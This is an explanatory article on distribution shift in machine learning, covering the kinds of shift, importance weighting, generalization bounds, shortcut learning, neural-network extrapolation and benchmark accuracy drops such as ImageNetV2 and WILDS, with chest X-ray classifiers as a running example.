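# Distribution shift: why AI systems do better on inputs like their training data, and what that means for rare, high-stakes cases

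## What is distribution shift?

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a machine-learning model's training examples came from and the distribution of inputs or answers it receives in use. A distribution here is a source of data, described as a set of probabilities. Nearly every deployed system faces some shift. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of an email filter that takes a few years to build, while the spam it must catch keeps changing. Models usually make more errors after a shift. Those errors matter most where mistakes do serious harm and examples are scarce, as with an uncommon disease or a storm stronger than any on record.

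### Training and testing

A model is a function $f$ with adjustable numbers, its parameters, written $\theta$. Take a classifier that reads chest X-rays. The input $x$ is an image, the correct answer $y$ is "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and the function turns $x$ into a prediction. A loss function $L$ assigns each prediction a penalty, near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Training means choosing the parameters that make the average penalty over the $n$ training examples as low as possible:

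$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Researchers call this empirical risk minimisation. The average is only a stand-in for the true risk, which is the expected loss over every case that the same source could produce. A hospital wants the true risk to be low, but nobody can compute it directly.

Training also fits the parameters to the particular training examples, so the loss on those examples is usually lower than on new ones. Engineers therefore hold back a test set of examples from the same source and measure the average loss on it. This gives a good estimate of performance on new examples from that source. If the classifier's true accuracy is 90%, a test on 1,000 films chosen independently will usually give a figure within about two percentage points of that.

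Both steps depend on the assumption that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that every example, including every future one, comes from one fixed distribution $P(x,y)$. "Independent" means that one example carries no information about the next. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues explain in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) that, under this assumption, the average training loss approaches the true risk as the number of examples grows, and minimising the training loss comes close to minimising the true risk.

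A test score estimates expected loss only under $P$, so by itself it gives no information about performance on data from any other source. Suppose two classifiers agree on every image the first hospital could produce and disagree on all others. They would get identical test scores, but at a second hospital, whose images all look different, one could be right every time and the other wrong every time. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) conclude more generally in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that if the two sources may differ without limit, performance after the move can be "arbitrarily poor". Using a score from one hospital to predict performance at another therefore requires an assumption about how the two are related.

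In practice, people often leave that assumption unstated. According to *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, developers of chest X-ray algorithms commonly test on films from the same population sample as the training films, so they estimate only internal performance. Castro and colleagues add that films at the new hospital arrive without confirmed diagnoses, so a drop in accuracy can be hard or impossible to measure.

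### Three ways a hospital can differ

The joint distribution splits into two factors:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)P(y|x)$$

The first factor, $P(x)$, describes how often each kind of image appears. The second, $P(y|x)$, is the probability of each diagnosis given the image, which the classifier is trained to approximate. The same distribution can also be split as $P(y)P(x|y)$, where $P(y)$ describes how common the disease is and $P(x|y)$ describes how the images of sick and healthy patients look. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on predicting students' answers, uses the two splits to define three kinds of shift according to which factor changes.

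Suppose a team trains its pneumonia classifier at hospital A and then installs it at hospital B.

In **covariate shift**, $P(x)$ changes while $P(y|x)$ stays the same. ("Covariate" is the statistician's word for an input variable.) Suppose hospital B has a different scanner, and its films have lower contrast. The correct diagnosis for any given film would be the same at either hospital, but the classifier can still fail because it only approximates $P(y|x)$, and training tuned the approximation to films like those of hospital A.

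The scanner example is slightly idealised, because a new machine can also change $P(y|x)$. Suppose it renders healthy tissue in the shade of grey that the old one produced for fluid. The same pattern of pixels then points to a different diagnosis. Amos Storkey, in the opening chapter of the 2009 book, treats changes of measurement separately as "domain shift", and Castro and colleagues call the medical version "acquisition shift".

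**Label shift.** Suppose instead that the scanners match but pneumonia is rarer at hospital B. $P(y)$ changes while $P(x|y)$ stays the same, because the disease looks the same on film at both hospitals. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Say 10% of patients at A have pneumonia, and a certain cloudy patch is nine times as common in films of patients with pneumonia as in films of those without it. The odds of pneumonia are 1 to 9 before looking at the film, and the patch multiplies them by nine, giving a 50% chance. At B, where 1% of patients have pneumonia, the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 1 to 11, or about an 8% chance. A classifier that still outputs 50% at B greatly overestimates the probability of pneumonia, though the same output would be correct for the same film at A.

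So label shift usually changes $P(y|x)$ as well. It has its own name because $P(x|y)$ stays the same, so anyone who knows the new disease rate can easily correct for the shift by redoing the calculation above.

**Concept shift.** Finally, hospital B changes the rule for what counts as pneumonia, perhaps by requiring a positive laboratory test. The films and $P(x)$ stay the same, but the new rule changes $P(y|x)$ directly, and some films that counted as pneumonia at A no longer do at B. A classifier that learned A's rule more accurately would not help, because it would follow that rule more closely on the films where the two rules disagree. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, rank this as the most severe kind of shift. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution without explicit assumptions about how the labels changed, and suggest that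 a hospital may have to relabel some of its data.

Real moves mix all three, and it is hard to tell them apart by looking at the classifier's behaviour. If it flags twice as many patients at B, the patients may be sicker or the scanner may be different. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) addresses this problem, which matters because different shifts need different remedies. Lightly recalibrating the outputs can often correct for a new disease rate, but only if nothing else has shifted.

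### Rare, recombined and outside

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the training distribution, whether or not it appeared in the training set. It is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs with nonzero probability, and the tail is the rare inputs within that set.

People often use "out-of-distribution" loosely for several situations that call for different expectations. One is a rare input that is still inside the distribution. For example, a patient whose heart lies on the right side of the chest is in the tail of hospital A's distribution. The hospital does see such patients, and a large enough training set would include some, so collecting more films from the same hospital helps.

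An input can also be new because it combines familiar parts in a new way. Tamang and colleagues illustrate covariate shift with a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, where the training pictures show dogs in front of grass. If raincoats and dark backgrounds occur elsewhere in the training pictures, only the combination is new. New combinations are unavoidable because there are so many possible ones. Twenty independent yes-or-no features allow more than a million. A new combination may be in the tail of the training distribution or outside its support, depending on how the data arose. If hospital A never uses its portable scanner on outpatients, a portable scan of an outpatient has probability zero there, however common outpatients and portable scans are separately, and collecting more films from A would never supply one.

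Other inputs fall entirely outside the support of the training distribution, such as a photograph of a hand given to the chest X-ray classifier. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a fox shown to a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs. No available answer is correct here, so the best the system could do is decline to answer.

We can't tell which case applies just from an input's absence from the training set. If some kind of input never appears among $n$ independent examples, its true frequency could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied the hospital problem using 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions, of which 112,120 came from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. If those 112,120 X-rays were independent, a kind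 of X-ray missing from all of them could still make up one in 37,000. However, they came from only 30,805 patients, so for a trait of the patient, such as a heart on the right side of the chest, the limit is about one in 10,000 patients, which is common enough for a large hospital to see regularly.

The boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution is also fuzzy for a single input. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested an ordinary image classifier on brightened test pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of two, three and four, with no clear point where the pictures stopped being in-distribution.

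Geometry doesn't provide a boundary either. Guérin and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that even ordinary test images almost never lie "between" training images, meaning that almost none can be reproduced by a weighted average of training images. Counting an image as ID only if it meets this condition would therefore exclude almost all ordinary test images. The boundary is even harder to draw for a language model trained on much of the web.

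### Hard is not the same as unfamiliar

AI systems can make errors on familiar inputs, and they don't always fail on unfamiliar ones. In the brightness experiment, the classifier got some unaltered test pictures wrong, including one of a frog, and it still recognised a cat at the highest brightness.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, show how to separate the two in a drop in accuracy. Their running example is a model that predicts from demographic information whether a person has a job. It scores 70% in West Virginia, which supplied its training data, and 61% in Maryland. Write $P$ for West Virginia, $Q$ for Maryland, and $S$ for a distribution over the kinds of people common in both. Let $R_P(x)$ be the model's expected loss on a person of type $x$ in West Virginia, and $R_Q(x)$ the same in Maryland. The increase in loss then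 splits into three parts:

$$E_Q[R_Q] - E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] - E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q - R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] - E_S[R_Q])$$

The first term is large if Maryland has more of the people whom the model already found hard to predict in West Virginia. The middle term measures concept shift, where the same type of person has a different chance of having a job in Maryland than in West Virginia. It covers only types of people found in both states, because a group with no members in West Virginia has no error rate there to compare. The last term measures poor performance on people who are rare or absent in West Virginia, and it is the only one that concerns unfamiliarity. The remedies range from reweighting the existing data for the first term to surveying the missing groups for the last.

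Inputs that seem unfamiliar can also be easy for a model. Researchers who predict the properties of materials often build an out-of-distribution (OOD) test by leaving whole chemical or structural groups out of training. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) examined many such tests and found that models did very well on most of them. In the numerical form the models use, most of the left-out materials lay within the region that the training data already covered. A high score on a test labeled OOD is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle distribution shift until someone has checked how the test data differ from the training data.

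### Where the terms came from

The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). The motivating cases were sample surveys and designed experiments, where the people or conditions observed differ in their mix from the whole population. Shimodaira's remedy was to weight each observation by the ratio

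$$w(x) = \frac{P_{use}(x)}{P_{train}(x)}$$

so that an input twice as common in use as in training counts double. With unlimited data, this weighting is the best choice when the model is too simple to match the true relationship. When the model can match it, ordinary unweighted fitting is best. The formula also shows why support matters: where $P_{train}(x)$ is zero the ratio has no value, and no weighting of the existing examples can stand in for the missing ones.

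*Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a 2009 book that grew out of a 2006 workshop on the subject, established the wider vocabulary. Its editors used "dataset shift" for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs, and kept "covariate shift" for the case where only the distribution of inputs changes. Storkey's chapter used "prior probability shift" for what most researchers now call label shift. In medicine, Castro and colleagues call it "prevalence shift".

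Researchers still define the kinds of distribution shift differently. In a 2025 survey, Tamang and colleagues recognise two main kinds, covariate shift and "semantic" or concept shift, and place the arrival of new classes under the second. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats label shift as a separate kind but illustrates it with a new class, which is more than a change in how common the existing classes are. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that this ambiguity can lead researchers to believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the gain holds only for the kind they tested.

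## Why does a model do better on inputs like its training data?

Training corrects a model only where there are examples. The average penalty has one term for each training example and none for any other input, so two functions that agree on the examples get the same penalty however much they disagree elsewhere. The model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on other things, such as the network's design, the training method and the random numbers the model started from.

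Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained a small network to predict $\sin(x)$ using only inputs between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, one full wave, then tested it on the next wave, from $\pi$ to $3\pi$. Its average error was 0.3% of the average size of the curve inside the training interval and 155.9% on the next wave. There, the network did worse than a model that always answered zero, whose error would have been 100%.

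The training data did not rule those answers out. Consider the polynomial

$$T_9(x) = x - \frac{x^3}{3!} + \frac{x^5}{5!} - \frac{x^7}{7!} + \frac{x^9}{9!}$$

Between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, the polynomial never differs from $\sin(x)$ by more than 0.007. At $2\pi$ and $3\pi$, where the sine is zero, the polynomial is about 12 and about 796, respectively. Someone with slightly noisy measurements from only the first interval could reasonably choose either curve.

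Holding back some of those measurements as a test set hardly helps, and Aguilar and colleagues proved a limit on how much it can. Suppose two candidate curves differ by $\varepsilon$ on the training interval (as a root-mean-square average), and each of $n$ measurements carries random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then no way of choosing between the curves can guarantee the right choice with a probability above

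$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the sine and the polynomial, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.0015. With 1,000 measurements and noise of 0.1, the limit is 59%, a little better than a coin toss. A million measurements would separate these two curves, but infinitely many others match the sine exactly on the interval and go anywhere they like afterwards. Data from outside are far more useful. At $x = 5$ the two curves differ by about 1, so a single measurement there is worth roughly half a million inside the interval.

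### Rare inputs count for too little

Often the inputs that cause trouble in use do appear in the training data, but rarely. Shimodaira's weight shows what goes wrong. It is the ratio $w(x)$ of an input's probability in use, $p_{test}(x)$, to its probability in training, $p_{train}(x)$, and it converts an average over the training distribution into an average over the cases met in use:

$$E_{test}[\text{loss}] = E_{train}[w(x)\cdot\text{loss}] $$

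The equation holds because the right-hand side adds up $p_{train}(x)\,w(x)\cdot\text{loss}$ over all inputs, and $p_{train}$ cancels, leaving the average loss under $p_{test}$. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) explain in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* that this is true only under covariate shift, and only if every kind of input that occurs in use has some probability in training.

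Suppose films from a portable scanner make up 0.1% of a classifier's training data and 50% of its work after installation. To reflect the mix of films in use, training would need to give each portable film a weight of 0.5/0.001 = 500 and each ordinary film a weight of about 0.5. Unweighted training gives both a weight of one. If the classifier got every portable film wrong, its training error would rise by at most a tenth of a percentage point, while its error in use would rise by as much as 50 points. This can happen even when the training procedure works correctly, because it minimises average error on the training data, and portable films barely affect that average.

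Applying the weights is the obvious fix, but it makes the estimate very noisy. A training set of 10,000 films would contain about ten portable ones, and those ten would carry half the total weight, so each mistake on one of them would add five percentage points to the estimated error. If the true error rate on portable films is 20%, the model could easily make no mistakes on those ten or make four, a difference of 20 points in the overall estimate.

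Statisticians measure this loss of precision with an effective sample size, roughly $n/E_{train}[w^2]$. In this example $E_{train}[w^2]$ is about 250, so the 10,000 weighted films give an estimate about as precise as 40 films drawn from the new hospital would. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) recommends penalising large values of $E[w^2]$ for this reason. Another remedy, which *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces to Shimodaira, is to raise every weight to a power between zero and one. With a power of one half, the weight of 500 becomes about 22. This makes the estimate less variable but biases it back towards the training mix.

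In some cases the noise makes the method fail completely. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, drew training and test points from distributions of different widths and gave the learning algorithm the exact weights. When the training distribution was 0.3 times as wide as the test distribution, the classifier's error stayed near 50% even with 5,000 training points. At 0.75 times the width, it learned fairly quickly. They explain the difference by showing that the variance of the weights is finite only if the training width is more than about 0.71 of the test width. Below that, a few outlying points receive enormous weights and effectively determine the classifier.

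(Large weights are not always a problem. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives the example of two bell curves of equal width with centres 0.05 apart. The weights grow without limit far from the centre, but almost no points from either curve fall there.)

If the first hospital had no portable scanner, $p_{train}$ would be zero for portable films and no weighting could help, because the weighted average would be the same whether the classifier got them all right or all wrong.

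In deep networks, the effect of importance weighting can also fade during training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tried weight ratios as extreme as 256 to 1 and found that the weights had a clear effect early on, which faded as training continued. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of these experiments with consistent results. A plausible reason is that a large network can eventually fit every training example, including the rare ones. The loss on each example is then so close to zero that it stays small even when multiplied by 500.

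Shimodaira showed that weighting training examples matters only when the model cannot match the true relationship between inputs and outputs. Gogolashvili and colleagues extended this result to kernel ridge regression, a flexible method that mathematicians can analyse exactly. A flexible enough model does not need weighting, but it still needs enough data in the region that matters, which weighting cannot provide.

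### A ceiling on the loss

How bad can the drop be? The best-known answer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Call the training source $S$ and the new source $T$, and let $H$ be the set of yes-or-no classifiers that the training method can choose from. For every classifier $h$ in $H$,

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T) + \lambda$$

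Here $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the classifier's error rate on the new source, and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is its error rate on the training source, which an ordinary test set estimates well.

The divergence $d(S,T)$ measures how much the two sources differ in ways that classifiers in $H$ can detect. Any two classifiers in $H$ disagree with each other on some fraction of inputs from $S$ and some fraction of inputs from $T$. The term $\frac{1}{2}d(S,T)$ is the largest gap between those two fractions over all pairs. It doesn't depend on the correct answers, so researchers can estimate it from unlabelled inputs, with a small extra term for sampling error. A common approximation is to train another classifier to tell the two sources apart. If that classifier does no better than chance, the divergence is probably small.

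The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in $H$ achieves on the two sources. A large $\lambda$ means that no classifier in $H$ does well on both, as might happen if the second hospital defined pneumonia differently. Estimating $\lambda$ requires correct answers from the new source, which are usually missing.

The proof compares $h$ with the best joint classifier, $h^*$. On the new source, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate there is at most their disagreement rate on the training source plus $\frac{1}{2}d(S,T)$. On the training source, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong. Adding these error rates and $\frac{1}{2}d(S,T)$ gives the bound.

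Suppose a classifier has 5% error at the first hospital, the largest change in disagreement is 30 percentage points, and $\lambda$ is 4%. The bound then guarantees an error of at most 39% at the second hospital. It allows for this large increase but doesn't predict it, since the real error could also be 5%, or even lower if the second hospital's films are easier. The divergence term reflects the worst pair of classifiers in $H$, but a hospital installs only one classifier. If that classifier relies on features that look the same in both places, its error may not rise at all.

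For very flexible models, the bound is often too loose to exclude any error rate. The two classifiers imagined in the previous section agree on every film from one hospital and disagree on every film from the other. If $H$ contains such a pair, $\frac{1}{2}d(S,T)$ equals one and the bound allows an error of 100%. A small $\lambda$ doesn't help much either. It means that $H$ contains a classifier that does well at both hospitals, but training on the first hospital's films may not find it.

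### Equal scores, different models

Whether training finds the right function can depend on chance. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

Models that fit the same data equally well can make very different predictions about what comes next. For example, a standard epidemic model has two unknown numbers, the daily transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ that a person stays infectious. Early on, cases grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, so the early counts determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.2 with ten infectious days gives growth of 0.1 per day, and so does a rate of 0.6 with two infectious days. Both fit the first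 weeks equally well, but the first epidemic peaks with about 15% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 1.5%.

Neural networks have millions of unknown numbers instead of two. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting parameters and the order of the examples. On ordinary ImageNet test pictures, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary pictures did not help predict its score on the pixelated ones.

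The fall from 75.9% to 19.7% affected every copy, so it comes from something they share. The spread around 19.7% is due to underspecification, because the copies differed only by chance. The spread is much smaller than the fall here, but it matters to anyone choosing between models, since they can't tell from the usual test which one is better.

The same team repeated the experiment with 30 copies of a stronger model that had first learned from 300 million other images. Average accuracy on the pixelated pictures rose to 55.5% and the standard deviation fell to 0.8 points, which was still about nine times that on ordinary pictures. More training data made the copies behave more alike, but they still disagreed with one another on about 6% of ordinary pictures and about 25% of pictures from ObjectNet, a collection that shows household objects in unusual positions and settings.

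A trained model often relies on a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a plain network, in which every unit receives every pixel, to tell stars from moons. Each of the 4,000 training pictures had one star or one moon on a blank canvas. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network reached 100% accuracy in training, but it had learned to use the position of the shapes rather than their appearance. When the team placed the shapes at random, its accuracy fell to 51.0%, about the level of guessing.

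That network made no mistakes on its training data. Position and shape each sort the training pictures perfectly, and the number of white pixels also works because the moons were smaller. No training example favours shape over the other two, even though people assume that shape is what the network is meant to learn.

Whether a network learned the shortcut depended on its design. Geirhos and colleagues trained a convolutional network on the same pictures, and it scored 100% both before and after they moved the shapes. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, and this one then averaged the results over the whole picture. Averaging discards most of the information about position, so the network could not easily use the shortcut and learned the shapes instead.

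In that example the network could ignore the shortcut without lowering its test score. Many real shortcuts do improve the score, because they contain information that the rest of the input lacks. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors draw around suspicious moles. The ink reflects a doctor's judgement, which may rest on things the photograph does not show. A classifier that ignored the ink would therefore score lower on the hospital's own test set, but it would be better to use on patients no doctor had examined.

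Collecting more pictures from the same clinics would only strengthen the evidence that ink predicts cancer. The pneumonia classifier that Zech and colleagues studied used a similar shortcut. According to Geirhos and colleagues, it learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token in the image, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

Models that are more accurate on familiar data generally do better on shifted data too, but Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that mislabelled examples combined with shortcut features can reverse this tendency.

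Networks can settle on shortcuts even when a better rule fits the training data equally well. Geirhos and colleagues attribute this to how training works. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps, tends to find simple functions first. Once a simple feature is enough to classify the training examples correctly, the standard loss is already close to zero, so little pushes the network towards a different rule.

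### What networks do beyond their data

Outside its training interval, the sine network's output was wrong, but it followed a smooth curve that eventually levelled off. The curve got this shape from the network's units, which flatten out for large inputs.

Most modern image networks use a different unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units computes a function made of straight pieces joined at bends. Training places the bends so that the pieces follow the data, and the final piece continues in a straight line past the last bend.

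In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed that the outputs of ReLU networks start to follow a straight line almost as soon as inputs leave the training range. They trained networks on various curved functions, moved outward from the training data in a fixed direction, and fitted a straight line to the outputs. The line explained more than 99% of the variation every time. The networks therefore failed on squares, cosines and square roots outside the training range, however well they fitted them inside it. The researchers also proved that the output of an idealised two-layer network of infinite width approaches a straight line in any direction away from the origin.

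If a network trained on $x^2$ between $-3$ and 3 continued along the slope at the edge of that interval, it would predict 51 at $x = 10$, where the right answer is 100, and the error would keep growing as $x$ increased. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) examined this case and found that more data from the interval improve the fit by repositioning the bends within it. Beyond the interval, the network's predictions still follow a straight line. The network also performs the same kind of calculation on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones, so a very wrong prediction can look as confident as a good one.

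In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight image and text datasets with inputs that grew steadily less familiar, such as digits rotated further and further from upright. The outputs usually drifted towards a constant close to the best guess a model could make without seeing the input. For a pneumonia classifier trained where 10% of patients have the disease, that guess would be a 10% chance of pneumonia for every X-ray.

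Kang and colleagues explain this by what happens inside the network. Each layer multiplies the signal from the previous layer by a table of weights. Training tunes these weights to the patterns that training inputs produce. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns less well, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer, and the output comes mostly from the fixed numbers that each layer adds regardless of the input. When the researchers set the signal to zero in a late layer, those fixed numbers alone produced something very close to the best constant guess. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reaches a related conclusion from the mathematics of training: a prediction builds up from corrections learned on training examples, and an input unlike any of those examples receives only weak or ambiguous corrections.

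This result is compatible with the straight lines that Xu and colleagues found, even though a sloping line does not settle on a constant, because the two teams moved away from the data in different ways. Xu and colleagues made the input numbers larger and larger. Rotating a digit puts its pixels in an unfamiliar arrangement without making them brighter, so its signal can fade instead of growing.

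The drift is a tendency with exceptions. Kang and colleagues found that it fails for adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered to cause a mistake, and they could not say exactly when to rely on it. Where it holds, it does little harm in a classifier, whose output becomes less confident as inputs become less familiar. It is a bigger problem in a model that predicts quantities, because the constant guess is an ordinary value and the unfamiliar case may be extreme. Weather models make this kind of error when they predict that an extreme storm will be closer to familiar strengths than it is.

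### When extrapolation works

Extrapolation can also work very well. Aguilar and colleagues retrained the sine network, changing only its input from $x$ to the pair $(\sin x, \cos x)$. Its error inside the training interval was still 0.3%, and its error on the next wave fell from 155.9% to 0.3%.

The pair marks a point on a circle, and the point returns to where it started each time $x$ increases by $2\pi$, so every input from the second wave lands on a point the network had already covered in the first. The change turned extrapolation into interpolation. It worked because the researchers knew the curve repeats. If the true curve had been the polynomial, the same network would have been just as accurate on the training interval but 99.8% wrong beyond it.

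Designers can also put such knowledge into the network itself. Xu and colleagues looked at the problem of finding the shortest path through a network of roads. A standard algorithm repeats one step, in which the distance to each junction becomes

$$d(v) = \min_u\,[\,d(u) + w(u,v)\,]$$

where $u$ runs over the neighbouring junctions and $w(u,v)$ is the length of the road between $u$ and $v$. The addition is linear, and taking the minimum is not. In a network that adds up the messages from neighbouring junctions, the ReLU parts must learn to imitate the minimum, and the imitation breaks down outside the training range. If the architecture takes the minimum itself, the learned parts have only the addition to handle. ReLU networks extrapolate that well, because straight lines are what they produce anyway. Networks built this way gave good predictions on maps of sizes and road lengths that were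 absent from training.

Even when the rule to be learned is linear, a network's accuracy outside its training data depends on which directions those data cover. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealised ReLU network recovers a linear rule everywhere if the training inputs surround the origin in every direction, and that two carefully chosen examples per input variable are enough. When they held one variable constant in training, or allowed some variables to take only positive values, the errors outside the data were much larger. They suggest that this is one way shortcuts do harm. If every camel in the training pictures stands in a desert, the data contain no examples in the direction "camel without desert" and do not determine how the network behaves there.

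Good features and good coverage are not enough if the model cannot use them. Aguilar and colleagues trained models on $x^2$ between 1 and 2 and tested them between 2 and 10. Taking logarithms turns this curve into a straight line, since $\log x^2 = 2\log x$. Outside the training range, simple linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.2%, while a neural network given the same logarithms had an error of 83.3%, hardly better than its 85.1% without them. Unlike in the circle example, the new inputs are still outside the training range after the change, so the model has to extend the line, which the neural network failed to do.

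*Into the danger zone* (2026) examines how far from the data stable prediction is possible if the function is assumed to be holomorphic, which means it is so smooth that a Taylor series reproduces it near every point. In principle, the exact values of such a function on a short interval determine it everywhere. In practice, small errors inside the interval can become huge outside it, just as the 0.007 between the sine and the polynomial grew to 796. The paper also cites a growing number of experiments in scientific computing where trained networks extrapolated much further than pessimistic guarantees would suggest. A guarantee has to cover the worst function that satisfies its assumptions, and real scientific problems are often easier than that worst case.

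*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) assumes instead that random noise affects the input before the unknown function acts on it. An input at the edge of the training range then sometimes acts like one just past the edge, so the recorded answer contains a little information about what happens there. The method is meant for new combinations of familiar factors, such as two treatments given together when the training data include each only on its own.

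In all these cases a person chose the assumption, but pretraining on a large and varied collection of data can also supply one. Aguilar and colleagues tested TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on many time series, by giving it the first sine wave without further training. Its error on the next wave was 8.9%, compared with 155.9% for the network trained from scratch. They then gave it the polynomial's values from the same interval. TimesFM again continued the series as a sine wave, with an error of 9.5% measured against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial that had produced the values.

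## How much accuracy is lost, and do better models lose less?

To measure how much accuracy a model loses under distribution shift, researchers test it on new examples from its training distribution and on examples from a different one. The difference between the two accuracies is the ID–OOD gap. This gap is easy to compute, but it combines the effect of unfamiliar inputs with any difference in difficulty between the two tests. Much of the research on the subject has tried to separate these effects.

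### A second ImageNet test

For almost ten years, researchers had compared image classifiers on the same ImageNet test pictures and kept the designs that scored best, so the designs might have come to suit those particular pictures. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) checked for this and became one of the best-known measurements of lost accuracy. The team collected 10,000 new test pictures, now called ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They searched the same photo-sharing site, Flickr, for pictures uploaded in a similar period, then showed online workers grids of 48 candidates and asked them to select those that belonged to a given class.

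Every classifier did worse on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 percentage points. The most accurate one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 pictures, chance accounts for a difference of about one point. A looser measure counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the model's five best guesses. By that measure, the best model of 2018 scored 90% on the new pictures, about the same as the best entry in ImageNet's 2013 competition had scored on the old ones.

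The classifiers ranked almost the same on the new test as on the old one, and each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new one. If the designs had merely come to suit the old pictures, later classifiers, which had been through more rounds of selection, should have gained little on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that reuse of the old test was unlikely to have caused the drop in accuracy, though they could not rule out an effect that lowered every classifier's score equally.

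They suspected the workers' choices instead. About ten workers judged each candidate picture, and accuracy depended heavily on the share who selected it. For the results above, the team matched those shares to the shares for the original test pictures, and accuracy fell by 11.8 points on average. When they chose only from pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, the drop shrank to 3.2 points. With the ten most-selected pictures in each class, the classifiers did 2.1 points better than on the original test. All of these pictures came from the same website and had correct labels, yet average accuracy varied by about 14 points depending on how the team used the votes to choose pictures.

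The matching may have made the new test harder, which would explain part of the 11.8-point drop. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of how clear a picture is, and a raw web search returns many poor matches for the search term. A picture with seven votes out of ten is therefore somewhat more likely to be an unclear one that scored too high by chance than a clear one that scored too low.

However, a test set can be harder for classifiers without being harder for people. Recht and colleagues also rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test set, and classifiers lost 3 to 15 percentage points of accuracy, while people were about as accurate on the new pictures as on the old ones.

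### Losses outside the laboratory

ImageNetV2 was meant to avoid a shift. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) instead collects ten datasets whose training and test data differ in ways that arise in practice. Seven of its results, all for standard training methods, are below.

| Task | What differs in the shifted test | Familiar score | Shifted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | New hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
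| Detecting heads of wheat in photographs | New region | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Naming animals in camera-trap photographs | New cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | Later years (worst region in both columns) | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Completing computer code | New projects | 75.4 | 67.9 |
| Spotting toxic comments | Worst demographic group instead of the average | 92.2 | 56.0 |
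| Predicting star ratings from reviews | Reviewer at the 10th percentile instead of the average | 71.9 | 53.8 |

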